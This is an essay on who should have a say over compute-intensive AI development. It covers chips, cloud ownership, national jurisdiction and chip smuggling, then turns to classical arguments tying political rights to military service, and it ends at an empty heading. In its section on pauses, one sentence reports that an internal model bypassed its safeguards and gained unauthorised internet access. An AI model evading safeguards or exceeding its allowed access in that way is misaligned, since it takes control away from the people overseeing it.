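# Who should have a say over compute-intensive AI development, and on what grounds

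## What compute is and what it means to have a say over it

Compute is the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is one of AI's three technical inputs, along with data and algorithms. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but two users cannot have the same chip at the same time, so somebody has to decide who gets it and for what. In the most advanced AI development, a few companies make most of those decisions, and a few governments could overrule them. Whether anyone else should have a say, and on what grounds, is a new version of an old political question. Writers on war and government argued long ago that those who bear arms must have a say because no decision can stand without their support, and one might argue the same for those who hold the chips.

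### Chips, training runs and how to measure them

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once. Training and running a model consist mostly of calculations that can be done at the same time, so, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains, these chips do the work far better than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Developers use fast networking equipment to connect thousands of them into a cluster, which works as a single machine, and house it in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy cooling and a large power supply.

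In training, software runs a model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, gives the model its general abilities, and shorter rounds of refinement follow. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but the total adds up when a popular product serves millions of people.

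Engineers measure computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The H100, a chip from the American designer Nvidia, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. At that speed, one chip would need about 1,600 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 chips would need about 29 days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster keeps every chip at its rated speed.

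FLOP measure the total work done in a run, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity consumed. Analysts measure capacity, the counterpart of kilowatts, in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The formula leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same score may differ in what they can train.

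The split of compute between training and inference depends on whose compute is counted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) held that inference takes most of it, citing estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia and Amazon. Those estimates date from about 2021 and cover all kinds of machine learning. At a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available, training and research can take more than inference. Using press reports of the company's finances, Epoch AI puts the 2025 compute spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI also estimates that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs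 behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, so a rule that gave outsiders a say only over final training runs would not have covered about nine-tenths of that research compute.

### Who can withhold what along the supply chain

Developers get compute through a chain of suppliers, each of which can withhold something the next one needs. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one of them can cut others off.

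The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. If ASML refuses a sale, or a government forbids the export, a chipmaker has to do without new machines or use older, much less efficient methods. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and divides its factory capacity among the firms that design them. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders.

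The designers, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, choose their customers and decide what their chips can do. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two Berkeley professors interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, want to use that power for a pause of perhaps ten years. With their co-authors, they propose that manufacturers stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Sastry and colleagues discuss building a licence into the chip, which would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed the licence. That would give a regulator control over chips long after their sale, though the paper calls the technique unproven. Memory makers also have leverage, because the best AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory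 in the same package as the processor, and a designer who cannot buy the memory cannot finish the chip.

Finished chips need a building and a power line. Local and national authorities grant or refuse the permits, and utilities decide when a site gets its electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power draw of the world's stock of AI chips, which passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

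Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies because building a data centre requires a large upfront investment. Five hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Whoever physically has a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a cloud company could help a regulator by securing models against theft, keeping records of use, verifying customers' identities and cutting off those who break the rules. Billing and technical data show the company how much compute a job used. They probably also show whether the job was training or inference, because an inference cluster needs constant internet traffic to serve customers, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site (Heim,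 Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). But the company cannot tell which data went into the model or which safety tests the developer ran without access to the customer's own code and files.

The developer, at the end of the chain, decides what the chips compute and who may use the resulting model. It has wide freedom from day to day, but only for as long as the contract and the power supply last. Further up the chain, a cloud company or an electricity supplier can stop a run that begins tomorrow, while ASML and TSMC can only shape what hardware exists in a few years' time.

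### The decisions at issue

The most basic decision is whether and when a large training run goes ahead. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company was ready to extend it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Both companies made these decisions themselves. A pause may also leave some research running. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, according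 to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

A cap limits a run or a programme without stopping it, and it can apply to the number of operations in a single run or to the share of a company's compute that goes to a given purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate the second kind with a hypothetical developer that spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, 19 per cent on serving customers, and 4 per cent each on safeguards and on other research, with most of the remainder idle. In their slower scenario, the share for making models more capable falls to 19 per cent, while serving customers rises to 51 per cent and safeguards and other research rise to 11 per cent each. They propose that companies publish such breakdowns, that independent auditors check them, and that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities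 research start in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year, but they admit to little confidence in any one detail. The categories are also hard to separate, because a developer can train its next model on the answers it gives to customers.

Someone has to decide who gets compute, as well as what it is used for. Google, for example, rents much of its compute to other firms or assigns it to other parts of its business, so its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use it. Governments take part in this decision when they buy computing time for university researchers who could not otherwise afford it.

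Someone could also have a say over a model's release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. But a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some risks may be worse there, where the model could more easily reach private code and its own weights. Because of such risks, Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors.

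The location of a data centre determines which government can inspect it, tax it or shut it down. A country that relies on data centres abroad therefore exposes itself to another state's politics. Siting is also a planning matter, and residents near the site will care about power and land.

### Degrees of a say

Here, having a say means having any recognised part in a decision. The part must be recognised, so a hacker who breaks into a cluster may be able to stop a run but has no say in whether it should continue.

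Suppose a developer plans to begin a large pretraining run. An outside safety institute has a consultative say if the developer must ask its opinion of the risks before starting but may go ahead against its advice. If a board of nine decides by majority whether the run starts, each member has a vote. Votes are weighted if partners share the cluster and each partner's vote counts in proportion to the H100-equivalents it contributed, so the largest partner may decide almost alone. A regulator has a veto if it can forbid the run but cannot order it. Control belongs to whoever alone decides whether the run begins, how large it is and when it ends. Anthropic exercised this kind of control when it postponed its own run.

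These arrangements could in principle be built into the machines. Sastry and colleagues sketch a shared "start switch" that would let chips begin a large job only after every designated party had signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons already have a comparable lock that requires several authorised people. Requiring every signature gives each party a veto, whereas requiring only five of nine would give each a vote. They present the idea as speculative and raise two objections. Giving many parties a veto may spread power, but it may also let any one of them block something that nearly everyone wants. And a party cannot judge a run without knowing a good deal about it, including facts that the developer has commercial reasons to keep secret.

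### Grounds for a say, and three claims about power

There are five main grounds for claiming a say over compute. A party can appeal to enforcement power if it can make others comply with a decision or stop anyone from carrying it out. Governments can appeal to public authority, because they make law for a population and answer for its safety. Those who paid for the chips, the buildings and the models can appeal to ownership. The people who build AI can appeal to expertise, on the view that they best understand what a training run may produce. Everyone else can appeal to being affected, because their work, safety or freedom may depend on a decision they did not make.

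The first of these grounds is easily misunderstood, because "the powerful must be heard" can mean three things. Take a cloud company that could cut off a developer in the middle of a training run. The factual claim is that such companies do get a seat when governments write rules for training, which attendance records could refute. The prudential claim is that governments would be wise to offer the seat, because rules that the company refused to apply would fail. Whether that is true depends on what the governments want to achieve and how likely the company is to refuse. The moral claim is that the company is entitled to the seat and would be wronged by being left out, which neither attendance records nor forecasts of its behaviour can establish.

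Whether it is prudent to negotiate with someone is a separate question from whether they are entitled to a say. An operator may be wise to negotiate with an intruder who has seized its cluster, but it does not owe the intruder a say in how the cluster is run. A worker whose livelihood depends on how a company uses a new model may be entitled to a hearing even if ignoring her would not hurt the company.

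Writing on AI easily moves from claims about who influences AI's risks to claims about who should decide how to manage them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that these risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. This is a factual claim about influence. Concluding that builders and governments should decide requires a further premise, such as that those who influence a danger have a right to manage it. UA.News reports that Amodei argues for legislation on the practical ground that only law will make every company comply. A critic can accept both points and still deny that Anthropic is entitled to help write the law.

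## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI compute

Anyone who claims a say because of power over compute has to show who has the compute, which is hard because cloud providers treat the number of chips at each site as highly confidential. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from the large cloud companies, and none could or would give a figure. Analysts instead work from chip sales, customs records, power capacity and press reports. These methods measure slightly different things, so the estimates do not always agree.

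### Ownership

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The data omit some owners and are weaker for the years before 2023.

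Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. That figure covers chips that Epoch AI infers were sold to companies based in mainland China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this does not mean the Chinese government owns them.

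These are shares of all the leading AI chips sold in recent years, about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (The Decoder reported 15 million in January 2026, based on an earlier count.) Some of those chips were still in crates or half-built data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows for the delay between sale and use by counting only earlier sales. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, and if they take two, about 12 million were.

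### Use

The companies that train the best-known models either own few of these chips or share them with the rest of a much larger business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The developer SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
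|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 31 per cent of the 20 million sold and 38 per cent of the 16 million probably operating. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for something other than frontier work, unless installation was slow. If only 12 million were operating, the five developers' share would be 51 per cent. The total would be 4.3 million if every developer were at the bottom of its interval, and 8.8 million if every developer were at the top. Independent errors in the company estimates would partly cancel out, but an error in a shared assumption, such as how much computing a megawatt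 supports, would not.

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers, including businesses that use Google's own Gemini models. Meta needs many of its chips for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, and outside estimates from mid-2025 divide its chips about equally between that work and frontier AI. Chips elsewhere probably serve smaller developers, models that anyone can download and run, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

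OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Their needs have grown too fast for them to build everything themselves. OpenAI's data-centre capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew even faster, about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more with each watt. The hyperscalers can finance construction on this scale from older businesses, although this spending now takes up most of their operating profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they rent and pay as they go from revenue and investors' money. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

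A cluster can be leased several times before it reaches its user. Epoch AI's 2025 list of large clusters records a plan for an expansion at Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Users can also change within months. At the end of 2025, xAI was using its own Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

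It is unclear what should count as a developer's use of compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise its total by perhaps a quarter.

Use of AI compute may become concentrated faster than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. As an illustration rather than a forecast, if two companies began with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless investment in chips and data centres, already nearly $1 trillion a year, becomes much larger.

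### Location

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in Epoch AI's dataset of AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The dataset covers only part of the world's clusters, and the gaps are probably worst for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

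Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate based on customs records and domestic production. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. A list of clusters omits sites that nobody has reported, while customs records can mislead when a shipper lies about the destination. Because the two methods fail in different ways, their close agreement on the American share makes it more credible. The American share of computing of all kinds is smaller, at 54 per cent according to an estimate by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

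The figures for China are harder to reconcile. Its companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, but about 10 per cent ended up in the country. Differences in period and method may explain some of the gap. Smuggling may explain more, because the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips.

### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

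Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways, from diversions out of legitimate supply chains and from sales within China. For the first estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. The largest source of uncertainty is the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, added an allowance for sales that bypass dealers, and arrived at 700,000.

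The final estimate is a weighted average of the two simulations. It lies close to the higher median even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the simulation with the lower median. Both simulations produce a few very large totals, and averaging such lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

Other estimates are of the same order, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk based his estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that figure, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's. If CNAS has misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from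 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but it does not prove that smuggling occurred.

Smuggled chips add substantially to China's compute but much less to the world total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips gives about 1.9 million, or 9 per cent of the world's compute, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. At the top of the interval for smuggling, China would have 2.8 million, more than half of it smuggled. These totals exclude compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US export rules generally allow.

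### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Many governments now want "compute sovereignty", by which they may mean several things. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide the idea into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the chip vendors are.

Three Oxford researchers studied public clouds, which rent computing to any paying customer. They chose nine providers (three American, three Chinese and three European) that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market, and counted their cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centres that customers can select as a location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in only 33 countries. The United States had 26, China 22 and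 the members of the European Union 27 in total. Nine of the 33 countries had only hardware suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in these regions, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

A count of cloud regions does not show how many chips each one has, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. China has nearly as many regions as the United States but only about a seventh of the computing power. The count also leaves out private clusters such as Colossus, and it goes out of date quickly. Six large cloud companies opened 15 new regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026).

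In South Africa, the answer differs at the levels of territory, provider ownership and chip supply. In their earlier census of October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found three cloud regions there, one of which offered AI chips. South Africa was the only African country in the census with AI compute on its territory, but none of it was South African-owned, because all six providers covered were American or Chinese. The chips were V100s, a 2017 model from the American company Nvidia. The South African government could inspect or close the site, the provider's home government could put pressure on the provider, and the US government could forbid Nvidia to sell a replacement.

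China had its own sites and cloud companies in 2023, but most of its cloud regions with AI chips used the same older Nvidia chip, and none offered the H100, which American rules kept out. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output of AI compute in 2026 to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

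Hawkins and colleagues also apply a stricter test, under which a country must host data centres that its own companies operate. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass, although counting smaller local providers outside the census might add a few more.

### How governments reach data centres abroad

International law gives a government two main grounds for regulating a data centre. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens on its own soil, and the nationality principle allows it to also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues therefore describe a company that runs a data centre abroad as a "jurisdictional hook" for its home government.

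Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Brazil. US officials have no right to enter it, but they can order the company's headquarters to hand over data stored there. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have passed laws of this kind. The US government might also order the company to report large training runs or cut off a customer. That would go well beyond access to data, and using companies that run data centres abroad to enforce AI rules is still mainly a proposal in research papers.

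Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing or planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States to find out how far such a policy could reach. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of the total by value, and domestic companies 11 per cent.

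These figures are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, found little on China, and used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. They could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. Some of those operators may be American, which would raise the American share, but the researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies, so they were more likely to miss a small local firm than Microsoft or Amazon. Even so, the results suggest how far American jurisdiction might extend. If American companies ran 56 per cent of the AI compute outside the United States and China, the US government could claim authority over roughly 82 per cent of the world's total, with 72 per cent on American territory and another 10 per cent run by American companies elsewhere.

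A state can claim jurisdiction over compute without controlling it. The host country, the operator's home country and the customer's country may all claim authority over the same machines, and the operator may face conflicting orders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think the host has the advantage, because other states can contest a law that reaches across borders and make it hard to enforce. Richardson and colleagues leave the outcome more open, arguing that it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

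Some governments already treat foreign operators as a problem. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) recounts the Canadian government's warning that foreign laws may apply to data in the cloud wherever the servers are. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under SecNumCloud, which is meant partly to protect sensitive data from foreign laws. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four tiers of sovereignty, with European ownership requirements that depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

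### Counting by owner, user, host or supplier

Several actors usually hold the same compute in different roles, as its owner, user, host or supplier. At Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana, Anthropic uses chips with a capacity of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon owns the campus and designed the chips, and the site is under American jurisdiction. Google comes closest to combining the roles, since it designs, owns and uses millions of chips, but it also rents compute to Anthropic.

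If votes on large training runs were allocated by H100-equivalents, the result would depend heavily on whether chips were counted by owner, user or host country. Counted by owner, Google would have about a quarter of the world's votes, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost none. Counted by use among the five frontier developers, OpenAI would lead with 28 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind with 26 and Anthropic with 19. If votes went to host governments, the United States would have 72 per cent, enough to outvote all the others combined. Whether a large share by any of these counts brings influence depends on what its holder can do with the chips, which is part of the comparison with military force.

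Any such allocation would need frequent revision, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them to match the computing power of about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

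## The classical argument that those who fight should be heard

Allocating votes by H100-equivalents would give the most political power to whoever had the most hardware. Many Greek cities similarly tied political rights to military equipment. A soldier generally had to supply his own shield or horse, so his wealth determined how he fought, and cities often reserved full political rights for men who could afford particular equipment. Aristotle, who analysed these constitutions in the fourth century BC, is the best-known source for the view that those who bear arms must have a say. He never set it out as a single argument, and his remarks support quite different conclusions.

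### Aristotle's four versions

In *Politics*, Aristotle calls rule by the many in the common interest a "polity", or constitutional government. In a polity, he writes, the fighting men hold supreme power and the citizens are those who possess arms (1279b). His reason is that large numbers of people rarely excel in every virtue but can excel in military virtue. Aristotle is mainly describing one kind of constitution, but he assumes that courage in war is a merit that counts towards ruling. Kopff, in *“The Man with Arms” at Aristotle, Politics 1.2.1253a34*, calls the link between arms and active citizenship an *endoxon*, a generally accepted opinion that Aristotle did not need to argue for.

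In his practical advice to lawgivers, Aristotle recommends confining government to those who carry arms (1297b). Benjamin Jowett ("should") and William Ellis ("ought") both translate the sentence as a recommendation. The rule excludes the poor, who could not afford arms. Aristotle would set the property qualification as high as possible while ensuring that people with political rights outnumber those without. He expects the poor to stay quiet if nobody mistreats them or takes their property, but he admits that rulers are not always humane.

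Aristotle also links differences between constitutions to differences in military forces (1321a). Only rich men can keep horses, so a country suited to cavalry tends towards a strong oligarchy, or rule by the wealthy few. Heavy infantry also favours the better-off, though less strongly. Light-armed troops and navies draw on the poor and favour democracy. From these observations about cause and effect, Aristotle draws a warning that oligarchs who recruit the poor as light infantry create a force that can defeat them. He advises them to train their own sons in that kind of fighting and give the people some share in government.

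Aristotle comes closest to the modern argument from enforcement power in his account of the ideal state (1329a). He holds that men who can use or resist force will never accept permanent subjection, because those who carry arms can always decide the fate of the constitution. On the basis of this prediction, he advises that the same men be warriors when young and councillors when old. Young soldiers would then have a reason to obey, since their turn to rule would come. He calls the arrangement both expedient and just, but he defends its justice separately, on the ground that it matches each task to merit, since the young have strength and the old have wisdom. The farmers who feed this state would be slaves or serfs with no part in it.

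Aristotle denies that power by itself creates a right. If it did, he argues, every act of a tyrant would be just, since a tyrant coerces others by superior force. He thinks those who contribute most to the political community deserve the largest share in it, and by contributing he means helping it to live well rather than paying for it. The contribution also has to be relevant, just as the best flute should not go to the player of noblest birth, because birth does not improve the playing. The same test casts doubt on a soldier's claim to a vote, since fighting well shows courage and perhaps loyalty but is weak evidence of good judgement about taxes or treaties.

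### The rowers of Athens and the soldiers at Putney

An anonymous critic of Athenian democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, argued in the *Constitution of the Athenians, wrongly attributed to Xenophon* that the poor are right to have more than the rich. His reason was that the poor man the ships and give the city its strength, far more than the hoplites, the heavy infantry, do. He probably wrote in the later fifth century BC, though Osborne, in *The Old Oligarch*, points out that no direct evidence identifies him or dates his work. Aristotle later held that a city did not have to enfranchise its rowers. He writes that the free men who serve as marines command the ships, and that a city with plenty of serfs and farm labourers will never run short of oarsmen.

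The remark carries some weight because its author disliked democracy. It is less certain how far he endorsed the rowers' claim. In the older translation reproduced by Fordham University, the poor only "seem justly" to have the advantage, and he later writes that he pardons the people for their democracy because everyone may look after his own interests. Service at sea also did not guarantee a vote. Athens needed metics, its resident foreigners, for its trades and its fleet, and he gives this as the reason nobody was allowed to hit them in the street, but they could not vote.

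In 411 BC Athens tried something close to what Aristotle later advised. A wartime regime called the Five Thousand limited the franchise to men with military equipment, and the *Athenian Constitution* attributed to Aristotle praises it. This limit excluded most of the rowers in a city that depended on its fleet, and the people soon took back the government.

About two thousand years later, English soldiers made the claim on their own behalf. Parliament's New Model Army had defeated King Charles I, and in October 1647 its officers and soldiers met at Putney to discuss the *Agreement of the People*, a draft constitution that would distribute seats in Parliament by number of inhabitants. Henry Ireton, a senior officer, took this to mean that every man would have an equal vote, and he objected. In the excerpts in Hanover College's *The Putney Debates, 1647*, he wants to keep the vote for people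 with a "permanent fixed interest" in the kingdom. He meant freeholders, whose land could not leave the country, and freemen of trading corporations, whose livelihood tied them to a town. Under the existing rule, a freehold worth forty shillings a year qualified a man to vote.

Ireton was worried about property. He argued that if every man had a natural right to vote, every man would have the same natural right to take any food or land he saw. Colonel Rich, a cavalry officer, added that people without a fixed interest outnumbered those with one by five to one and might vote to make all estates equal.

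Colonel Thomas Rainborough's main reply was that no man owed strict obedience to a government he had had no voice in choosing. "The poorest he that is in England hath a life to live", he said, in the fuller text of Liberty Fund's *1647: The Putney Debates*. His argument is an early form of what philosophers now call the all-subjected principle, the view that everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it. Because it did not depend on the war, it would also cover men who had not fought.

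Rainborough drew a second argument from the soldiers' service. He asked what they had been fighting for, if the result was to give power to rich men and make the soldiers slaves. Ireton's rule was especially hard on men who had lost their money in the cause, since anyone whose estate fell below forty shillings would lose his vote. Another soldier, Edward Sexby, whose speech appears in Spartacus Educational's *Putney Debates*, said that the "poor and meaner of this kingdom" had preserved it.

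Ireton's answer applies to any claim based on service. He said the soldiers had fought so that one man's will would no longer be law. They would have the benefit of laws made by an elected Parliament, and they were free to trade and acquire estates. On this view, service entitles people to what they fought for, so those who claim the vote because they served must show that they fought for it. The day after the debate, a committee proposed to enfranchise men who had served Parliament before June 1645, along with those who had voluntarily supplied it with money, horses or arms. The proposal, which never became law, would have treated the army's backers the same as its soldiers.

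### Whether massed infantry widened political rights in Greece

Many historians have accepted Aristotle's story that government passed from kings to cavalrymen and then, as heavy infantry grew stronger, to a larger number of citizens. These infantrymen, called hoplites, carried large shields and spears and fought in a close formation called a phalanx. On the traditional account, farmers of middling wealth could afford this equipment, their cities came to depend on them, and they gained political rights as a result. Victor Davis Hanson, one of the account's best-known defenders, calls the governments these farmers created "broad-based".

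In *Hoplite Wars* (2026), Bret Devereaux reviews the case against this account and largely accepts it. The case comes from the historian Hans van Wees, who started with the property classes of Athens, the only Greek city for which a complete schedule survives. The *zeugitai*, the class traditionally identified with the hoplites, needed a yearly income equal to 200 *medimnoi* of grain, or about 10,000 litres. That implies a farm of around 7.5 hectares, large enough for the owner to live on rents or slave labour, and Athenian territory had room for few farms of that size. Van Wees puts the *zeugitai* at between 5.6 and 25 per cent of the population he was counting. Together with the two richer classes, they would have supplied less than half of the hoplites that Athens deployed, or barely half if the threshold later fell to 150 *medimnoi*. The rest must have been *thetes*, the lowest class,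 who fought in the same line but had fewer political rights. Sparta's *perioikoi* also fought as hoplites, though they were not citizens.

From this Devereaux sketches a typical city, which he calls a "landlord's republic". A privileged hoplite class made up 10 to 20 per cent of free citizens, another 20 per cent or so fought as hoplites without the same rights, and the remaining 60 to 70 per cent could not afford to. Part of the dispute comes from different ways of counting. Hanson puts full-citizen hoplites at about 20 per cent of adult residents in Boeotia, the region north-west of Athens, but those residents include women, and men too old to fight. Devereaux calculates that Hanson's figure implies nearly 45 per cent of free households, compared with about 25 per cent on van Wees's side.

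The evidence for both accounts is thin. Athens may not have been typical, and the farm sizes and population totals are modern reconstructions. But if van Wees is roughly right, many Greeks fought in the phalanx without full rights, so military service cannot have been enough to win those rights. Democracy eventually enfranchised the *thetes* who fought as hoplites, but it enfranchised poorer *thetes* at the same time.

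Matt Simonton suggests another way armies could change politics in his study of how hoplites resisted takeovers by oligarchs. Oligarchs normally tried to stop ordinary people from gathering and talking, but they could not easily do so in a military camp, where discontented men could meet in small groups, compare grievances and see how many they were. A single public incident could then set off a mutiny. At Mende, during the Peloponnesian War, a Spartan commander manhandled a supporter of democracy in front of the troops, who rose against him and brought down the city's oligarchic regime. The soldiers had power there because they could act together. The same organisation could also protect a government. At Argos, a popular leader kept the citizens on armed watch tribe by tribe, which scattered a group of plotting oligarchs among men who outnumbered them.

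### Conscription and the vote since 1816

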